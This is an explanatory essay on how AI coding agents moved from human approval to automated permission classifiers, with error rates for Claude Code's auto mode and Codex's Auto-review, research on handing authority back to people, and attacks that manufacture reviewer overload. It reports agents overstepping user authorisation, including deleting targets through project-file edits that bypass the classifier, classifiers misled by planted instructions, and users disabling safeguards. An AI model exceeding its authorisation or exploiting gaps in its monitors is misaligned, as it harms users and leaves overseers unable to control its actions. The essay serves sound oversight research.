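People change their behaviour in response to a threshold they know about, and AI agents that can read the rule or learn from its effects may do the same, unlike motors and generators, which don't react to a relay being set to 59.3 Hz. A designer who tests a trigger on past data is testing it on behaviour from before the trigger existed.

How people respond to a trigger depends on what it does to them. Suppose a company pauses all low-priority agent work when 50 requests are waiting for review. At 45, employees who want to avoid the pause have a reason to submit everything they have, which pushes the queue past 50. If the company instead lets agents act without approval at 50 requests, anyone impatient with review has a reason to game the trigger by keeping the queue long. In both cases, the number of waiting requests no longer reflects only how busy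 the reviewers are.

Pausing one route also shifts work to the others. If a company holds requests from its main coding agent during a busy afternoon, employees may run the same tasks through a different tool that has no review. The load on reviewers would appear to fall while unreviewed activity rose. The pause needs to cover every route to the same action, as the price bands cover every venue that trades a share.

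China's rule also shows why the second stage of a response should be far enough from the first that people can use the time the first one gives them. A system that pauses requests at 50 and hands authority to the agents at 55 would probably reach 55 within minutes of resuming. Designers should also plan the restart as carefully as the pause, because on 24 August 2015 exchanges stopped trading easily but had trouble reopening with too few buyers.

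## How AI agents moved from human approval to automated checks

The safe default for coding agents used to be to stop and wait for a person, much as it is for a stock exchange. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced an automated check that can approve actions instead, and both gave tired reviewers as a reason.

### Why requests multiply

In a coding agent, a language model proposes an action, such as running a test or deleting a file. A program on the user's computer carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user can approve an action, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

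Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for permission less often because it works inside a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit one folder and run local commands without asking, but it needs permission for anything else, such as using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

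At a rate of 7%, an agent that acts every ten seconds would make about 26 requests an hour. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro usually has three or four sessions open at once, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published. Four such sessions would produce about 104 requests an hour, more than twice what the reviewer in the earlier queue model could handle.

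Besides approving 97% of requests, many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, though Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

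Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, including a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. Nobody was reviewing individual actions in sessions like these, so an automated check can only add protection. Users who do read their prompts could lose protection if the check replaces their own review.

### How auto mode decides

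Anthropic described Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, newer versions start in it on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

1. The program applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running tests, lets it through. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, such as those for Python.
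2. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review, apart from edits to a list of protected files. Anthropic's reason is that users can inspect these edits later through version control, which records every change.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a *classifier*, a second AI model that decides whether the action may run. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
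4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same information again, reasons about it, and either clears the action or blocks it.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The program removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate filter scans those results before Claude reads them.

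The classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results. When Anthropic instead withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

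The default rules block actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared project. A user can often lift a block by naming the specific action. To allow a force-push, for example, the user has to say which branch it applies to.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, mainly sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier can only block a leak it recognises, and in March it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts.

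Limits that users state in conversation are even less dependable. The classifier will enforce "don't push", but the program shortens long conversations and may drop the message that contained the limit. Anthropic also lets a developer's exception override some of an organisation's own block rules. A deny rule sets a firm limit because it stops the action before the classifier is involved.

### The first published error rates

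Anthropic's March figures show what each stage contributes:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. An *overeager* action is one where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate for these actions "the honest number", but the test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

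In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't agreed to a force-push.

In March Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who had been skipping the checks. It said switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

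### One dangerous command each

By August, Anthropic was claiming more broadly that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for what it called a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

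The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught nearly everything the attentive testers caught, and 800 more. Its catch rate also stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%.

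The testers may have assumed the environment was disposable because the projects weren't their own. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging by the March figures, auto mode appears far more selective than that, at least on Anthropic's own traffic.

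Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is too wide for these problems to explain easily. If people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still catch only 54%. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode does better than people who approve commands out of habit when the danger is obvious. It can't show how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer, or how either does when the danger is hard to spot.

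### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at that level or above, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

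This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flags 381 sessions in manual mode, including all 24 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 1,000 in auto mode, again including all 24, the rate is 2.4%, even though the modes are equally dangerous.

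Anthropic didn't match the users or their tasks either. People may choose manual approval because their work is risky. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents regardless of which review method is better. The AI grader may also miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

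Anthropic worked on deliberate attacks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

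Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 ways of planting malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average even with the permission checks bypassed, so the resistance came mostly from the models themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents in 2026, welcomed the results and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" (Willison, 2026), but he wanted more independent confirmation.

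### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on a different kind of task. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 ordinary requests with unclear limits. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people have similar jobs. The researchers had an exact list of the targets the agent was allowed to touch. They ran Claude Code in auto mode and examined the 253 actions in which it tried to change something.

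| Actions | Unauthorised | Let through | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows a gap in the design. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored objects, it often edited the project file that listed them. The classifier never reviewed those edits because step 2 lets edits inside the project through. The agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade anything. This is a practical problem for teams whose project files control live systems.

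Auto mode still helped a little. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with the checks bypassed.

Ji and colleagues say the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An AI model did most of the labelling, though a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

Unstated rules largely explain the failures. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a Chinese agent (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's checker missed 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one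 user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't say that other people's files were off limits.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
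| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures aren't a ranking of the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 unauthorised actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three separate passes.

Stronger checking models didn't reliably help. Misses fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the program treats as a block. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did, and they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 complete reruns. However, the added sentences came from the researchers' answer key, and real users would probably leave something out.

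Neither an automated checker nor a human stranger can enforce a rule that nobody has given them. But the person who typed the request usually knows whose files they meant. This gives human approval an advantage that a better classifier can't replace, but only if the user reads the approval prompt. Writing down the limits at the start gives the checker some of the user's knowledge, much as naval officers write engagement rules before an attack.

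### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a sample of 10,000 actions, this reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

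| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading files, and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, proposed actions and standing project instructions | User's messages, proposed actions, their results and the agent's visible messages |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
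| What happens at the limit | The user gets prompts again | The agent's turn ends |

Codex's reviewer has more information and can look up missing facts, but it also reads more text that an attacker or the agent could use to mislead it. Neither company's reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning. On synthetic tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions.

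The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, more than the 97% approval rate that Anthropic regards as a sign of careless users. This is another reason not to judge reviewers by their approval rate.

OpenAI's Auto-review feature gives the AI system as a whole more authority, because 713 actions that used to need a person's consent no longer do. The main agent still has to ask as often as before. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

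The reviewer can also approve actions the user hasn't authorised. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

### Helping the reviewer instead

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people review agents badly but draw a different conclusion. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They want developers and employers to redesign the work around the reviewer:

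- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it for review as a whole.
- Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention, and a missed one can lead to a break or a change of task.
- People who benefit from an approval don't give it.

They also worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, tired reviewers may teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

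Critics object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate the results a search engine gives them, whereas with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They agree with critics that better explanations would help, but warn that explanations can also make people trust a system too much. They concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to limit their reliance on AI.

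Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute this position, because it compared auto mode with a stream of separate prompts, which is close to the design that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. Their paper doesn't show that redesigned human review would beat a classifier either, since much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. An experiment that gave testers fewer, better prompts and regular breaks could settle much of this disagreement, but nobody appears to have run one.

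Combining human approval with automated checks might work better than using either alone. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. But people wouldn't see a dangerous action that the model mistook for routine, so someone would also need to check a sample of the approved actions.

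### A standing delegation

Auto mode and Auto-review are standing delegations. User fatigue was a reason for introducing them, but neither measures the user's workload, so they keep the same authority when the user is rested.

Anthropic's August results compare auto mode with typical users, so they don't show that it decides well enough to replace a careful user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can switch modes for such work, which makes auto mode adaptable automation as well, but they have to remember to switch.

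Auto mode has one trigger that shifts authority while the agent is working, and it shifts authority back to the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. False alarms alone should rarely cause this, since at the March rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 actions on average to accumulate 20. Reaching the limit sooner suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or, as Anthropic thinks more likely, that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

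The trigger returns very little control to the user. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt, so someone who approves out of habit immediately gives up that control. The user may also have been away for hours and have little idea what the agent was doing. If Claude Code is running with no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, whereas in the March design the program stopped the whole run.

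### Agents that proceed when nobody answers

Some deployed agents take more authority when a user doesn't respond, but none appears to measure how busy its reviewers are and take more authority when they fall behind.

Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan before it writes code. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if the user goes to another page, a timer eventually approves the plan, and it tells users there is "no need to babysit". A second agent now reviews plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this review reduced task failures by 9.5%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the work did any harm.

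Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, had a much shorter timer. According to Cognition's documentation, Devin by default gives the user 30 seconds to comment on a plan before it proceeds. In its announcement of Devin 2.1, Cognition described a different rule, under which Devin waits for approval only if it is unsure of its plan. The newer rule makes Devin's authority depend on its own confidence, so Devin would go ahead with a wrong plan if it was confident in it.

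These timers aren't load triggers, since a user may be silent because they are at lunch or happy with the plan. But like the veto timer on the uncrewed boats, they run out more often when people are busy. A plan is usually less dangerous than a missile launch, and users can often inspect the finished code before they adopt it. Proceeding without a reply is harder to defend if the plan includes something irreversible.

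A timer that counts silence as a refusal can still leave an agent with more authority if the refused request was to enter a more restricted mode. In the coding tool Cursor, an agent in Plan mode proposes changes without making them. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window at the time, the agent receives a message that the user rejected the switch. A user who asked for Plan mode and then looked away could return to find the agent already writing code.

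The research prototype *Hedwig* (2026) adjusts an agent's authority based on the user's record of approvals. In a test with simulated users, the agent skipped its usual check-in for low-risk plans when the user had approved 95% of requests, but it still had to check in about security-sensitive files. This would suit a user who approves most requests because the agent does good work. But an exhausted user who has stopped reading the requests would produce the same record, and the agent would then ask even less often.

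## Returning authority to people

A rule that gives a machine more authority also needs a condition for taking it back. Most of the adaptive systems that Rusnock reviewed use the same kind of measurement for both decisions, so the computer returns the work once workload falls or performance recovers. This can make authority switch back and forth while workload hovers near the threshold. It also assumes, often wrongly, that people are ready to resume as soon as they are less busy.

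### Preventing rapid switching

Suppose an AI system decides requests by itself whenever ten or more are waiting, and people decide whenever there are fewer. Over 16 minutes, the number waiting each minute is:

7, 9, 10, 9, 11, 9, 10, 8, 11, 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 6, 5

Authority changes hands eight times. Three times, people get it back for a single minute and then lose it again.

One remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting a lower load threshold for returning authority than for taking it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses the same idea. Another remedy is a *minimum holding time*, during which authority can't change back even if the load changes.

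| Rule | Minutes when authority changes | Switches | Minutes under the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover at 10, return below 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Takeover at 10, return at 5 or fewer | 3, 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Takeover at 10, return below 10, but the machine keeps authority for at least 5 minutes | 3, 8, 9, 14 | 4 | 10 |

The holding time works less well here because the machine can take over again a minute after it returns the work. If people also kept authority for at least five minutes, there would be only two switches, but people would get no help when the queue reached 11 and 12. Hysteresis also has a drawback, because it leaves the machine in charge for twice as long as the single threshold does, and for half of that time fewer than ten requests are waiting.

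The example assumes that the queue is the same length whoever decides. In practice, a machine that takes over will probably clear the queue quickly, so a short queue is weak evidence that people could cope. Suppose requests arrive at 60 an hour and the reviewer can handle 48. If the machine cuts the queue to five and hands authority back, the queue grows by 12 an hour and reaches ten again after 25 minutes. The return rule should therefore also require requests to be arriving more slowly than people can decide them.

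Measures of strain can mislead in a similar way, because the body doesn't recover all at once. Rusnock cites an experiment in which people's heart readings recovered during eight-minute breaks but their blood pressure did not.

### Relief or awareness

Rusnock used a simulation to compare rules for returning control to the operator. The simulated operator reported changes on a map while looking for threats in video from a ground robot. When the operator's estimated workload reached 24 on Rusnock's scale, the computer took over the map.

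One set of runs varied the minimum holding time and used 24 as the threshold in both directions. The other varied the return threshold and checked the workload every tenth of a second, so there was almost no holding time. These are averages over the six combinations of tasks and difficulty that Rusnock simulated:

| Return rule | Average estimated workload |
|---|---|
| No automation | 14.5 |
| Return below 24 | 12.1 |
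| Return below 10 | 11.9 |
| Return below 5 | 10.1 |
| Hold for at least 1 second | 9.7 |
| Hold for at least 10 seconds | 6.9 |
| Hold for at least 30 seconds | 5.7 |

Longer holding times reduced the operator's workload but also their awareness of the map, and most of both changes came within the first ten seconds. Return thresholds reduced workload less but preserved more awareness. Rusnock concludes that a designer should choose a holding time to reduce workload, and a return threshold if the operator needs to keep track of the situation.

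This trade-off is plausible, but part of it follows from how Rusnock measured awareness. One of the two measures was the share of time the operator spent watching the map, which necessarily falls when the computer is handling the map. Lowering the return threshold from 24 to 10 made almost no difference, probably because simulated workload jumps when a task starts or ends and is rarely at intermediate levels.

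The bigger limitation is that switching has no ill effect on the simulated operator. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation’s Unintended Consequences*, looked for such effects in real people. Forty participants, mostly mid-career military officers, did several tasks at once for 20 minutes. Every five minutes, one task switched between manual and automatic control. Pupil size and self-ratings suggested that people worked harder for up to 30 seconds after a switch, although their scores didn't change significantly. At least one of the three switches also changed the difficulty of the other tasks, which may explain some of the extra effort.

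Fifteen of the 40 didn't immediately notice that the computer was in control, despite training and six cues. If a switch takes 30 seconds to absorb, a holding time of ten seconds could use up more attention than it saves. Holding times for real overseers should probably be minutes long.

### Why people resume badly

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, explains why it is hard to hand control back to people. Operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine in an emergency doesn't get that preparation.

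Bainbridge also pointed out that skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced. Machines tend to hand over control when something has gone wrong, which is when the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and often has neither. The same applies when an automated check returns only the requests it couldn't settle, as Claude Code does after repeated blocks.

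Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends a choice. The level of help varied by group, from none to full automation. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood less well what the facts meant. The loss was smaller for groups that had kept a part in the decisions.

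Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. A screen of current facts alone is therefore unlikely to prepare someone to resume control.

The division of work that performs best in normal operation may also be the worst for recovery when the automation fails. Endsley and Kaber (1999) found in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but that removing people from this work hurt their recovery after a failure. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had examined the degree of automation systematically, and that their results were mixed.

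Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long people need to take back control. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only enough time for the average driver would give the slowest drivers far too little. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control. They steered more steadily when the car returned control at regular, predictable times than when it did so because they had looked away from the road.

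Short spells of automation may do little harm. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) summarises US Navy research in which people alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated. Their manual performance didn't suffer when they took the task back. In another experiment, the computer ran a task for 40 minutes, people did it for ten, and the computer ran it for another 40. People got worse at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes, recovered fully after the manual spell, and then declined again at about the same rate.

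This is a good reason to give people some of the work back at intervals during a long overload, if they can manage it. It is less informative about loss of skill, which can take months and wouldn't appear in an afternoon-long experiment.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, near thunderstorms, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes earlier.

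The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings became valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had any training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The cockpit also had no clear display showing that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. They had to work out what had failed while flying an aircraft that had become harder to control.

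The autopilot had a sound reason to stop, since it relied on airspeed. But it returned the whole task to the crew at once, without warning, just as flying became difficult. A load trigger would not have prevented this, because the crew had been flying an ordinary cruise until then. A safe default might have, because keeping the nose and the engine power roughly where they were would have kept the aircraft flying while the crew worked out what was wrong.

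Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude and kept control, so suddenly returning authority to the crew isn't always disastrous, but a designer can't count on every crew to manage it.

### A procedure for handing back

Suppose an AI system has decided 300 requests during a busy afternoon, and the load has now fallen. A reasonable hand-back has five steps:

1. **Summarise what the machine did.** Totals are enough for routine decisions. The summary should list irreversible actions and unusual decisions one by one, so that people can check them.
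2. **List what is pending.** This includes half-finished actions, deadlines and any case the machine couldn't settle, along with what will happen if nobody decides it.
3. **Return the work in stages.** People start with a modest number of ordinary requests. Difficult cases wait, if they safely can, until the reviewers have caught up with events.
4. **Confirm acceptance.** A named person says that they now have the authority. Pilots do this aloud when one takes the controls from the other, so that both know who is flying.
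5. **Set an expiry time.** The machine's extra authority ends at a fixed time unless somebody renews it, even if the return condition never occurs.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence with AI agents. The best evidence for the first, second and fourth steps comes from hospitals, where doctors hand patients over at the end of each shift. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that introduced I-PASS, a standard handover that includes a summary of the patient, a to-do list, and a restatement by the doctor taking over. Medical errors fell by 23%. The hospitals also trained their staff, and the study compared the periods before and after the change, so the procedure may not have caused the whole drop.

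Experiments with pilots support confirming acceptance, but they also suggest keeping the summary short. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did simulated flight tasks while a computer took over some of the tasks and gave them back. Pilots understood the situation much better when they could choose whether to accept a switch than when the computer forced it on them. Their workload rose and their multitasking got worse when displays explained what the automation was doing and why.

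Vogl and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. Someone who takes back an afternoon of decisions needs more explanation than a pilot who takes back one task. A one-page summary that links to the details would be a sensible compromise.

### When authority expires

An expiry time limits the damage from a faulty return condition. If a broken sensor keeps reporting that the reviewers are overloaded, hysteresis will keep the machine in charge indefinitely. With an expiry time of an hour, somebody has to look at the situation at least once an hour. Unlike the veto timer on the uncrewed boats, an expiry time reduces the machine's authority when nobody responds.

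Authority that lapses unless renewed may return to people who are still overloaded, because they may have been too busy to renew it. If requests are still arriving at 60 an hour and the reviewer can handle 48, returning them all to the reviewer will soon produce a backlog or careless approvals.

This is a strong objection to returning every decision at expiry, but expiry doesn't require that. Where a safe default exists, an AI agent can lose its extra authority while its requests wait. It could keep reading files and drafting changes, for example, but hold anything irreversible until a person is free. The queue may grow, but the delay is usually less harmful than a bad decision. Some minutes before expiry, a warning should go to someone outside the overloaded team, who can renew the authority, find more reviewers or let the agent pause.

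Expiry is much harder to justify where there is no safe default. A ship could be left defenceless if its automatic mode switched itself off during a missile attack. In such cases, the timer should probably sound an alarm and leave the mode on, or narrow the machine's authority to threats that can't wait, such as missiles already closing on the ship. The risk is that the crew forgets to turn the mode off and it endangers friendly aircraft.

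Renewal can also become a habit. A manager who extends the machine's authority every hour for a month has in effect made it permanent without deciding to. A limit on consecutive renewals, say three, would force the organisation to either hire more reviewers or show that the machine decides well enough to keep the authority permanently.

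## Preventing manufactured saturation and gamed triggers

A manager who keeps renewing the machine's authority may be too busy to do anything else, but someone may also want the overload to continue. A load trigger gives people a reason to cause overload on purpose, because overload then changes what the machine may do without asking. *Manufactured saturation* is overload that someone or something causes, deliberately or through its incentives, and that raises the machine's authority or weakens review. It can come from an outside attacker, the organisation that runs the system, or the AI system itself.

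### Mass raids and decoys

Russian strikes on Ukraine generally begin with many hundreds of attack drones, accompanied by decoys. *Four Years On*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes their purpose as "to probe and saturate Ukrainian air defences". Cruise missiles follow closely. On the night of 9 July 2025, Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*.

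Decoys make manufactured saturation cheap. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that a decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and an attack drone $50,000 to $70,000, and that Ukraine's defences can't tell them apart. Suppose a defence system gave its computer more authority once there were 30 unidentified tracks. Thirty attack drones at $50,000 each would cost $1.5 million. With ten of those drones and 20 decoys at $2,500 each, the attacker would spend $550,000. De Greef and Arciszewski's workload model would count every unidentified decoy as a difficult track. The attacker gains if the computer is easier to fool than the crew. For example, it might waste missiles on decoys, as USS Jarrett's gun may have wasted rounds on chaff.

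Flooding Ukraine's air defenses seems to have worked for a while. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October, Unmanned Airspace reports. The rate then recovered, even though the raids grew. KAS, a German political foundation that tracks the air war, reports that 987 of 5,131 drones got through in December 2025. In May 2026, Russia launched a record 7,503 drones, but Ukraine stopped 91.5% of them and only about 640 got through. KAS figures also show that on four nights in February with around 400 drones each, the rate never fell below 89%, slightly better than the month's average of 87%.

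These rates describe the whole defence, including its guns and missiles, so they can't show how overloaded the crews were. KAS also bases at least some of its figures on reports by Ukraine's air force. But the rates suggest that a defender can handle a mass attack by adding capacity. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) credits a dense network of cheap short-range weapons and dispersed teams. It also quotes a US Army officer who describes small units taking over local air defence from higher headquarters. Spreading authority among more people relieves a bottleneck without giving a machine more freedom to fire.

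A mass drone attack strains the defenders even when it fails. Ukraine's F-16s and other Western fighters have shot down well over 2,500 drones, and Breaking Defense reports that the fighters can't sustain the flying hours this takes.

### Repeated login prompts

Many companies require users to approve a prompt on their phone after entering a password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger hundreds of these prompts in a short time. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that users may eventually approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they assume it is genuine.

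If a user wrongly approves 2% of unexpected prompts and each decision is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred prompts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of getting at least one approved. Real users may become suspicious, which lowers the figure, or exasperated, which raises it.

Uber's *Security update* (2022) reports that in September 2022 an attacker, who had probably bought a contractor's password, repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account at the ride-hailing company. The contractor didn't approve the login requests at first but eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts, gained wider permissions, and downloaded internal messages and information from an invoice management tool. Uber was still investigating at the time of the update but had found no sign that the attacker had reached its databases of sensitive customer information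 or the systems that run its apps.

Attackers commonly flood people with prompts. DomainTools, a security company, cites Verizon's 2025 breach report, in which 14% of social engineering incidents (attacks that manipulate people) involved this method.

Uber's contractor had one advantage over the people who supervise some AI agents, because an unanswered login prompt doesn't grant access. If silence had counted as approval, as it does with the veto timer on the uncrewed boats, the attacker could have gotten in just by keeping the contractor busy.

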